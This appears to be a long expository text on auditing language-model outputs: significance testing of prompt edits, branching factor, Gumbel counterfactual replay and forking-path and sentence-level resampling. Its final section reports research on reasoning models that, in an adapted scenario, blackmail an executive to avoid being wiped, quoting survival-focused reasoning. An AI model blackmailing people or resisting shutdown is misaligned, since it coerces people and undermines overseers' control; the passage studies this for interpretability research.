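In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before it. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles (a comedian, a robot from the future, a conference reviewer and a child) to change them. Across GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, five of the eight tests of the other roles were significant at the 0.05 level, and none of the eight tests of medical roles was. In GPT-4, the effect size was 0.32 for the comedian and 0.22 for the doctor.

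For the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests of medical roles and 6 of 28 tests of other roles were significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust. But Llama 3.1 8B fitted the expected pattern as well as GPT-3.5 did, with significant results for none of the medical roles and three of the other roles. Each test used the 0.05 threshold, so about one in twenty should be significant even if no role had any effect. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of edits when an auditor tests many edits.

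In the second case study, models gave advice on heart disease for invented patients. Some edits to a patient's details, such as a new name, should not change the advice, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should. The best model was the one that responded to the largest number of relevant edits while responding to no more than a set percentage of irrelevant ones. That model was Phi-3 when the limit was 1 percent and Mistral 7B when it was 5 percent.

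The third case study kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' answers with GPT-4's. Only SmolLM's and Llama 3.1's answers differed significantly. Those of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, did not. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are very unlikely to answer alike, so this result more likely reflects too few samples or an insensitive measure. Rauba and colleagues do not report how many outputs they drew per prompt, so it is difficult to tell which explanation is right.

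### What a significant result means

Whether a result is significant depends on how similarity is measured. All four medical roles became significant when Rauba and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with energy distance, and also when they kept the divergence but used any of three other embedding models. The effect sizes also varied considerably between embedding models. The doctor's fell from 0.21 to between 0.03 and 0.07, but the child role had the largest effect with every embedding model. With one of the other embedding models, the medical roles had effect sizes of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.36 for the comedian and 0.48 for the child.

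The extra detections may be correct, because trivial edits can have real effects. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great. It answered yes 87.0 percent of the time when they wrote "RA Fisher" and 94.8 percent when they wrote "R.A. Fisher". They ran each version 168,700 times, but about 210 runs of each would usually be enough to detect a difference of this size. With enough runs, nearly any edit may have a statistically significant effect.

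Acharyya and colleagues therefore compare an edited prompt with a set of prompts that the auditor regards as equivalent, such as "Professor R.A. Fisher worked as a statistician". They count the edit as having an effect only if its rate of yes answers differs by more than a chosen margin from that of every equivalent prompt they sample. This test flagged the missing full stops far less often but still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". It works only for yes-or-no answers, and the smallest number of runs that met their limit on false alarms was two million.

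An auditor who finds a real and sizeable shift still has to read the outputs to learn what changed. An edit to the pharmacy prompt could make the chatbot refuse more often, recommend paracetamol or adopt a warmer tone, and each of these changes might give the same p-value. If reading the outputs suggests a particular category, testing it on a fresh sample is safer, because anyone who looks through two sets of outputs for a difference will probably find one by chance.

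A non-significant result also does not show that two distributions are equal. In the role experiment, no role had a significant effect once the prompt reached 800 tokens. A long prompt may eliminate the role's effect, or the effect may have become too small to detect with that sample. A crude similarity measure could also miss the change.

Comparing only $P_0$ with $P_1$ can also miss a change in the outputs. Suppose the chatbot refuses half the time, the edit makes it refuse every time, and the similarity is 1 when two outputs are both refusals or both non-refusals, and 0 otherwise. In a large sample, about half of the pairs within the original sample match. About half of the pairs across the two samples also match, because each refusal from the edited prompt has an even chance of being paired with a refusal from the original one. The test therefore detects no difference, although the refusal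 rate has doubled.

Energy distance avoids this problem because it also uses the pairs within the edited sample, all of which match in this example. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use it in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* to apply the method word by word. They replace each word of a prompt with words of similar meaning, sample outputs for each replacement, and highlight the words whose replacement changes the outputs most. In one example, a request for legal advice, the person's name affects the outputs even though it should be irrelevant. This version ranks words by their effect on the outputs as a whole, whereas other searches look for an edit that pushes a particular outcome past a threshold.

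### How many continuations are live in practice

How much a sample misses depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens that are live options at each step. They start from the entropy $H$ of the distribution over whole texts, a standard measure of uncertainty, and average it over the $N$ tokens:

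$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\ln p(y \mid x), \qquad B = e^{H/N}$$

A model with branching factor $B$ is as unpredictable as one that chooses among $B$ equally likely tokens at every step. Over $N$ steps, the second model could produce $B^N$ equally likely texts.

Yang and colleagues compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions tuned as assistants. Tuning typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, and at the start of an output the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 60 billion effective continuations and the assistant about six. The narrowing may come largely from a few stock openings. When the researchers had a small assistant model supply single words such as "Sure" wherever a large base model's predictions were uncertain, the base model's branching factor also fell.

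The branching factor usually declines as the output grows, even in base models. To see why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again as the model continued, which suggests that conditioning on its earlier output narrows a model's options.

Even with a low branching factor, a small sample can't cover all the possible texts. At 1.2 per token, a 200-token answer still has about $7 \times 10^{15}$ effective versions. But most of those versions differ only in wording, so a sample can cover the common outcomes. Tuning may also change how much a single output contains. Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to the removal of unhelpful content and to longer answers that combine information from several base-model responses.

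The branching factor is also a poor guide to rare outcomes. If a model chooses one token 99 percent of the time and otherwise chooses a token that leads to a completely different output, its branching factor at that step is about 1.06. A sample of 100 outputs would miss the second branch 37 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues' measurements also exclude much of the tail, because at each step they sample only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. Angell and colleagues tested only tuned assistants, and most of the harmful outputs they found were far too rare to affect an average like the branching factor.

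Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can change course late in an output. They took a reasoning model's answers to multiple-choice questions (the model was Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek's outputs), kept the text before the 25th or the 200th token, and had the model regenerate the rest. Accuracy dropped substantially in both cases. They conclude that the model had committed to a path and that departing from it later is more likely to cause errors, so branching early is the better way to get varied answers.

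The result from Yang and colleagues is weak evidence that late branches are worse. If the original answers are a fair sample and the settings stay the same, a fresh continuation comes from the same distribution as the one it replaces. Some answers will get worse and others better, but the average accuracy should not change, wherever the cut falls. A large drop therefore suggests that something else differed, such as the sampling settings, a length limit, or a selection of originals that were more often correct than usual. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this. Resampling from a point inside an output is still a sound way to measure how the outcome probabilities change along it, but it requires a new sample for every position.

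## Replaying the same random draws after a change

Resampling might show that leaving out the customer's age lowers the pharmacy chatbot's refusal rate from 70 to 40 percent. But the customer may want to know whether the chatbot would have answered on that occasion if the message had not mentioned an age. Answering that requires a same-noise counterfactual, in which the prompt changes but the random draws stay the same.

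### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies them to text generators. Association concerns which things occur together, such as whether customers who give their age get more refusals. Intervention concerns what generally happens when someone changes something, such as what the refusal rate is after an investigator deletes the age. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one past case if something had been different, given what did happen.

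What happened in a particular case can change the estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine a court case about a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. If she died soon after the refusal, her cancer was probably aggressive, so scans would have been less likely to save her than to save a patient who died a couple of years later. Survival statistics for all patients don't reflect this difference. For the chatbot, the relevant facts about the individual case are the random draws. A small change to the prompt could have reversed a refusal that only narrowly beat an answer, but it might have made no difference if the draws strongly favoured refusal.

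### Adding noise to the scores

To reuse the draws, an investigator needs a description of sampling that separates chance from the model's calculations. The Gumbel-max trick provides one. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number $u_v$ between 0 and 1, converts it into noise $g_v$, adds the noise to the token's logit, and picks the token with the largest total:

$$w = \arg\max_v\,(z_v + T g_v), \qquad g_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$$

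Noise of this form follows the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. The noise is the only source of randomness. After a change to the prompt, the program computes new logits and adds the old noise to obtain the same-noise counterfactual.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of reusing the original random draws. A model says that its favourite colour is blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues with fresh draws, it might thank the user for asking. With the original draws, it continues, "It is the color of lavender." Their program stores the state of the random number generator at each position, which takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary.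 Restarting from the same seed would misalign the draws with their original positions, because the continuation starts partway through the text.

Suppose a model can answer a question "yes", "no" or "maybe", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it answers "no". A change to the prompt makes the probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows one possible set of draws, using the log probabilities as logits.

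| | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before the change | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Total before | −0.31 | **0.10** | −1.80 |
| Logit after the change | −0.22 | −1.90 | −3.00 |
| Total after, with the same noise | **−0.02** | −0.60 | −2.50 |

With these draws, the answer would have become "yes". The change raises the total for "yes" by 0.98 relative to "no", and "no" had won by only 0.41. If the noise for "no" had been 2.0, "no" would have led by 1.11 before the change and still won after it.

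An investigator who knows only that the answer was "no" has to average over all the noise that could have produced it. For "no" to win both times, it has to beat each rival at whichever moment that rival was stronger relative to it. With Gumbel noise, the probability of this is

$$\frac{1}{1+\max\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3},\frac{0.8}{0.15}\right)+\max\left(\frac{0.1}{0.3},\frac{0.05}{0.15}\right)} = 0.15$$

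The change halved the probability of "no" from 0.3 to 0.15, so replaying the draws that produced "no" gives "no" again in half of the cases and "yes" in the other half. It never gives "maybe", because the change halved the probability of "maybe" too.

### Inferring the noise behind an existing text

Few texts come with a record of their noise. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore infer noise that could have produced a given text, working through it one position at a time:

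1. Draw the winning total for the token that the model actually wrote. This total follows a Gumbel distribution centred on $\ln\sum_v e^{z_v}$.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on its own logit, allowing only values below the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total, which leaves the noise.

Many sets of noise values could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra positions get fresh noise.

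Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of changes to a model. One method, MEMIT, edits a model's weights to replace a single fact. They used it to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. Other methods steered a model's internal activations towards honesty or from male to female biographies, or trained the model to follow instructions. For each method, the original model continued 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, and the changed model then continued the same openings with the inferred noise. A perfectly targeted edit would have left almost all of these sentences unchanged, since hardly any concerned the Louvre or koalas.

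MEMIT changed the sentences least, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent between the originals and their counterfactuals. (Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.) Among the larger changes, Llama 3 8B described an Egyptian weightlifter as a squash player after instruction training. But Ravfogel and colleagues note that these distances don't directly measure how much an edit altered the model's probabilities, because small differences in token choice quickly accumulate.

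They also tested 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6 percent of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and 45.4 percent kept it in Paris. The edit often changed unrelated details too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became Pope Hadrian. With fresh draws, the edited model would probably produce "Paris" less often, because the noise here was inferred from sentences that all contained that word and so tends to favour it.

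### Why the outputs cannot settle the answer

Instead of using the Gumbel-max trick, a program could divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per answer, draw a single uniform random number, and return the answer whose interval contains it. If the order is "yes", "no", "maybe", the interval for "no" originally ran from 0.6 to 0.9. After the change, the interval for "yes" extends to 0.8, so two thirds of the draws that gave "no" would now give "yes", compared with half under Gumbel noise. Reordering the answers can change this fraction.

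| How the program samples | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One uniform draw, order yes–no–maybe | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One uniform draw, order yes–maybe–no | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

*Probability of each answer after the change, given that the original answer was "no"*

All three programs output "yes" in 60 percent of runs before the change and 80 percent after it. They differ only in which runs switch answers. Ordinary runs cannot reveal this, however many there are, because each run uses either the old prompt or the new one. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. Oberst and Sontag (2019) demonstrated the problem for choices among several categories in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, while studying whether a different treatment policy would have saved particular patients.

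To rule out odd results, they proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ occurred, and a change multiplies its probability by at least as much as it multiplies the probability of $j$, then the outcome should not switch from $i$ to $j$. The third row of the table violates this condition, since "no" sometimes becomes "maybe" although both probabilities halved. Gumbel noise always satisfies it. In this example, any mechanism that satisfies the condition gives the answer 1/2. Stability prevents "yes" and "maybe" from turning into "no", so the 15 percent of runs that say "no" after the change must all come from the 30 percent that said "no" before it.

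Ravfogel and colleagues also justify the Gumbel choice with a model of human decisions that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The model adds independent noise from one common distribution to each option's fixed score, then selects the option with the highest total. With more than two options, the noise must be Gumbel for the resulting probabilities to match the softmax. This makes the mechanism unique only if one accepts Thurstone's model. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice as an appeal to precedent and a simple first step.

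Haugh and Singal are more sceptical of stability. They imagine a treatment that leaves the probability of a bad outcome at 20 percent, lowers the probability of a middle outcome from 30 to 20 percent, and raises the probability of the best outcome from 50 to 60 percent. If doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, a patient who had the middle outcome without it could not have had the bad outcome with it. Stability still allows this change, because the middle outcome became less likely and the bad one did not. They also show that mechanisms other than Gumbel noise satisfy stability, and they recommend calculating the lowest and highest answers that any plausible mechanism allows. With no assumption about the mechanism, the probability that "no" would have become "yes" in the earlier example lies anywhere between 1/3 and 1.

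A text generator has an advantage over a patient here because somebody wrote its sampling program. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern systems for running language models, including the widely used vLLM, sample with the Gumbel-max trick because it is efficient on graphics processors. For a chatbot on such a system, Gumbel noise is part of how the program works, not just an assumption. But the counterfactual then depends partly on the sampling software, so the answer to a customer's question "what would have happened?" could be different if the operator had installed another sampler, even with the same model and the same probabilities.

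The choice of sampler matters much less for averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate fictional census records, then switched each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men, although the two sexes had identical median incomes in the original records. Resampling the records after the switch would also reveal an average effect like this, given enough runs. Replay adds a matched pair for each person, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

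### When the texts diverge

The noise is tied to a position and a token, regardless of what the token means there. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot wrote "I can't advise on that", and after a change to the prompt it begins "I really can't". The noise that helped select "advise" in the third position now applies where "can't" belongs, and the fourth position, where "advise" would fit, gets the noise that had favoured "on". After this shift, replaying the noise does little more than fresh draws would to keep the new reply close to the original.

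Chatzi and colleagues' stories show how unpredictable the effect of a change can be. In the original, Captain Lyra finds a legendary island, reaches for its treasure and ends up alone. When they renamed the captain Maeve and replayed the draws, the story matched the original for several lines, but then Maeve wished for the return of a lost love and got a happy ending. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words. Across 4,000 altered replies to ordinary chat prompts, continuations with replayed draws were closer to the originals than continuations with fresh draws. Replaying a single uniform draw per token also kept continuations closer to the originals, but less so than replaying Gumbel noise.

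The problem is worse when a token's meaning depends on context. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. An investigator asks what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Replay makes "2" more likely because the agent picked "2" before, even though it now means the opposite. If the new situation offers a fourth option, replay has no original noise to use for it.

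Pona and colleagues therefore hold the meaning of the action fixed. They assign each action to a category that makes sense in both situations, such as "cautious" or "courageous", and infer noise for the category instead of the tokens. Applying that noise to the category probabilities in the new situation gives a counterfactual category. They then choose among the actions in that category in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model facing the lion would pick options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent, and only options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the counterfactual category is "cautious", the agent picks option 1 with a probability of 40 percent and option 3 with 60 percent. The method needs only sampled outputs, not the model's logits, but it requires many samples and a classifier to assign the categories.

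In one test, they steered GPT-2 XL from male to female biographies and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The most likely profession changed in 4 percent of 250 biographies with their method and 40 percent with token-level replay. In another, they replaced the last word of a Reddit comment's opening and tracked the emotion of the continuation. The emotion changed in 2 percent of cases with their method and 32 percent with token-level replay. The gaps were smaller when a language model, rather than people, devised the categories. For the Reddit comments, the category then changed in 27 percent of cases with their method and 54 percent with token-level replay.

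These results show that the method preserves the chosen category, as intended, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. If steering a model towards female biographies also changes people's professions, an auditor might want to find that side effect, and a method that preserves the profession will tend to hide it. Working with categories also doesn't remove the non-identifiability, because the investigator still has to assume how chance selects a category. In the example with "yes", "no" and "maybe", replacing the words with whole categories of text would leave the arithmetic unchanged.

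### Replaying a student's writing

The noise is also useful in practice when nobody needs to know what would really have happened. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses this noise to show students a better version of their own work. The method infers the noise that would have made a language model write the student's text, changes the target score in the prompt, and generates a new text with the noise multiplied by a factor $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new text closer to the student's.

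They compared the same trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without replay. On summaries by school pupils, replay raised similarity to the original from 0.32 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between the target scores and a judge's scores for the new texts fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. On longer essays by university students learning English, replay raised similarity from 0.22 to 0.48, but agreement fell from 0.61 to 0.40.

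Four English teachers then compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries each. One rewrite in each pair came from the Gumbel Machine and the other from a model instructed to make minimal edits. The teachers judged the Gumbel Machine's version more similar to the pupil's summary in 64 cases and less similar in 39, with 97 ties. They found neither version significantly more useful overall.

These rewrites are not strictly same-noise counterfactuals. A student plans and revises rather than sampling tokens from Llama, so McNichols and colleagues describe the model as a proxy for the student. They also multiply the noise by $\beta$, which they set to 0.1 for the summaries and 0.05 for the essays. Multiplying by 0.1 is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 0.1, so even the proxy model would not have written these texts with the same draws at its original setting.

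### When the scores are not reproducible

Replay assumes that the model computes the same logits whenever it gets the same text. But computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), this affects chatbots even when each calculation is repeatable, because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Fixing the seed therefore reproduces the noise but doesn't guarantee the same logits. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different outputs.

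The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two tokens have nearly equal totals. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities that four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters gave to the same tokens in repeated runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Rounding is therefore most likely to disturb a replay at the positions where a different token had a real chance of being chosen.

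Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched when a second system recomputed a text with the same seed. Their check feeds the original text back in at every position, so one mismatch cannot affect the next. A replay builds on its own earlier tokens, so a mismatch can change later ones. If exactly 98 percent of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, a 200-token answer would be identical only about 2 percent of the time.

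Higher-precision arithmetic reduces the problem, although *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that it cannot guarantee identical results. Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size can guarantee them, provided the model, program and hardware also stay the same. An investigator without such software can at least replay the unchanged prompt several times. If the pharmacy chatbot sometimes answers instead of refusing with the same prompt and the same noise, a single replay without the customer's age cannot show that the age caused the refusal.

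## Finding the points in a sequence where the outcome is decided

If the pharmacy chatbot refuses a question 70 percent of the time, the chance of a refusal is 70 percent before the reply begins and 100 percent by the end of a reply that refuses. The chance may have risen in one jump, perhaps at "can't", or gradually. To find out, an investigator can cut the reply off at each position, have the model finish it many times, and count the refusals. The foil at each position is whatever else the model might have written from there.

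### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues published a token-by-token version of this procedure in 2024. They start from one output, the base path, which they generate by greedy decoding, and then work through it in three stages:

1. At each position $t$, list the tokens that the model might have written there. They kept up to ten tokens, each with a probability of at least 5 percent.
2. For each of these tokens $w$, keep the base path up to $t$, put $w$ next, and have the model write $S$ continuations. They used 30.
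3. Apply the outcome map $R$ to every finished text. They had another language model extract the final answer.

The share of each outcome among the continuations estimates $o_{t,w}$, the outcome distribution after token $w$. Averaging over the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives the outcome distribution at position $t$:

$$o_{t,w} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x_{<t},\, w,\, y^{(s)}), \qquad o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

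Here $x_{<t}$ is the prompt plus the base path before position $t$, and $y^{(s)}$ is one continuation. $R$ returns a list with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and a 0 for every other outcome. (The formula in the paper also weights each continuation by its own probability. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so a plain average is the usual estimate.)

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has written "I", and the only candidates for the next token are "can't", with a probability of 0.7, and "can", with a probability of 0.3. Of 30 continuations after "can't", 29 are refusals. Of 30 after "can", only 3 are. The probability of a refusal before the choice is

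$$0.7 \times \tfrac{29}{30} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{3}{30} \approx 0.71$$

Once the chatbot writes "can't", the probability rises 26 percentage points to 0.97. If it had written "can", the probability would have fallen to 0.10.

The formula also limits where jumps can occur. Because $o_t$ is an average over the possible next tokens, a token that the model was 99 percent likely to write cannot change any outcome's probability by more than one percentage point. A large jump can occur only where the model could easily have written something else that would have led to a different outcome.

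To test for sharp changes, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each distribution to its distance from the starting one, $y_t = \lVert o_t - o_0 \rVert_2$. They then fit a statistical model that divides this series into straight-line segments and estimates the probability that it contains $m$ breaks, or change points. They accept that a base path has at least one if

$$\frac{p(m \ge 1 \mid y)}{p(m = 0 \mid y)} > 9$$

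which means a probability above 90 percent.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the base path, the most common final answer among the continuations was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia", and from there nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. When the researchers asked the model how confident it was in its finished answer, it gave a figure near 100 percent, even though the answer had been uncertain until token 34. Other forks were less obvious. In a word problem about electricity, the most common final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" or wrote "by".

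They analyzed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks, all with GPT-3.5:

| Task | What the model has to do | Base paths with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve maths word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
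| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Not every change point marks an interesting decision. In many LastLetter outputs, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer itself, so the test only found where the answer appears.

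The survival rate in the last column concerns tokens that the model could have written but did not. The hazard $h(t)$ is the combined probability, at position $t$, of all tokens that would move the outcome distribution more than a set distance (here 0.6) from the one that follows the base path's token. The standard formula for the probability of getting through every position without drawing such a token is

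$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(t')\big)$$

The paper prints $1 - \prod h(t')$ instead of the standard $\prod (1 - h(t'))$, probably by mistake. With hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 at two positions, the standard formula gives 0.72 and the printed one gives 0.98. The printed formula's value would also rise as the text grows, whereas the paper's plotted curves fall.

Survival was low even for CoinFlip, which had no change points, because small hazards accumulate. A hazard of 2 percent per token leaves a survival rate of $0.98^{80}$, about 0.20, after 80 tokens. This is not the chance that a rerun would give the same answer, because a rerun usually departs from the base path early, at some harmless difference in wording, after which the remaining hazards on that path no longer apply.

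### Most of the fluctuation is noise

The method takes a lot of compute, about a million tokens per base path, and a rate near 50 percent estimated from 30 continuations still has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A base path can have hundreds of positions, so some apparent jumps will be due to chance. Bigelow and colleagues had to adjust their test by hand because it gave false positives on paths where little changed.

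Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the fluctuation disappears with more samples. They drew 1,000 continuations per candidate token for two multiple-choice questions, and 200 per token for a set of 100 questions. With more continuations, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp changes remained. They also divided the continuations into separate batches and compared the estimates. On logarithmic axes, the differences between batches shrank with a slope of −0.49, close to the −0.5 expected from pure sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$.

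The 2024 paper concluded that language models are often a single token away from a very different answer. The newer results suggest that this is true at only a few positions. But *Forking Fast* did not repeat the GPT-3.5 experiments, so it cannot show how many of the change points in the table were real.

The 100-question dataset took 1.77 billion tokens, which few auditors could afford to generate. To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers developed a program that looks for change points, then combines the answer counts of neighbouring positions. It gives nearer positions more weight and never combines counts across a change point. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many continuations. They estimate the overall saving at about 15-fold in the flat stretches, or about 4-fold if estimates at the forks have to stay equally accurate.

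The method saves least at the largest forks, where an investigator most needs accuracy. Where the distribution shifted by more than 20 points between neighbouring positions, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. The method's 90 percent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 percent of the time, so the researchers recommend using its estimates without the intervals. Sampling at more widely spaced positions also saves tokens, but sampling only every 16th token effectively missed the forks. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, fairly short outputs and two models with 8 billion parameters. An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

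Another way to save tokens is to resample only where the next token is uncertain. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), resampling from positions where this uncertainty rises most gave about 1.36 times as many distinct final answers as resampling from positions at the other extreme. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) branch at the token where the model's confidence is lowest. This uses up to 30 percent fewer tokens than sampling whole answers, with similar accuracy overall. But uncertainty is only a rough guide to where the outcome is decided, since it may be between two wordings of the same idea.

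The 2024 results seem to conflict with this approach, because change points were slightly more common at *high*-probability tokens. Under the limit on jumps described above, a large change cannot start at such a token. The test may instead have marked the position just after the fork. For example, once GPT-3.5 had written "Mia", "Sara" was nearly certain. Noise in the estimates may also have contributed.

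### The importance of a sentence

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they respond, often thousands of tokens long. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resample it sentence by sentence. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. At every sentence, they had the model finish the chain 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

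$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p'(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ when the model rewrites the sentence, and $p(a)$ is its probability when the sentence stays. If the sentence has no effect, the divergence is zero. If it changes the probabilities of two answers from 50–50 to 90–10, the divergence is about 0.51.

When the model rewrites a sentence, it often restates the same idea, and we can learn little from that about what the idea contributed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only the rewrites that differ enough in meaning from the original, as measured by sentence embeddings. Few runs are usable when the model nearly always writes the same thing at that point. They warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten usable runs.

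An older method is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. The two methods can disagree, as they did on a problem about how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's chance of answering correctly fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to.

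Across the 20 chains, forced answers made calculations look most important. Resampling gave higher scores to sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier work, and the same pattern appeared in a second model. This may be because a plan largely determines which calculations follow.

The divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. A sentence that raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 90 percent gets the same score as one that lowers it to 10 percent, and a shift between two wrong answers also counts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the signed change in the probability of the model's final answer. In one chain about a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this probability did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates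 of point A, the probability rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

The two sentences look equally important on the page. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps by reading them, even the best model scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Steps that matter are also rare. For the smallest model they tested, with its "thinking" mode off, only 1.8 percent of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Resampling every step to find them takes a lot of compute. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes predicting a sentence's importance from the model's internal activations instead.

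### When a removed idea comes back

If a sentence is removed from a chain of thought, the model may write the same idea a few sentences later, so the removal seems to have no effect even if the idea matters. Macar and colleagues measure this as resilience. They cut the chain just before a sentence, have the model continue, and look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they cut again at that sentence and repeat. The resilience score is the number of rounds for which the idea keeps returning. They then compute the divergence again, using only runs in which the idea never returns.

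Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on misaligned agents. An AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe the system and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains that led to blackmail. Some sentences in these chains express a wish to survive, such as "My primary goal is survival," and a reader might easily take them as the motive for the blackmail.

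The experiment did not support that reading. Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them completely gave a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, roughly equivalent to moving a blackmail rate of 50 percent by two to four points. Sentences that plan the blackmail had a larger effect. When removed ideas were allowed to return, all the categories had looked about equally important.

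The measure itself may partly explain the result for planning sentences. A chain that ends in blackmail will usually contain a plan to blackmail someone, so discarding every run with such a plan also discards most of the runs that end in blackmail. This would tend to exaggerate effects, so it does not undermine the finding that self-preservation sentences had almost no effect.

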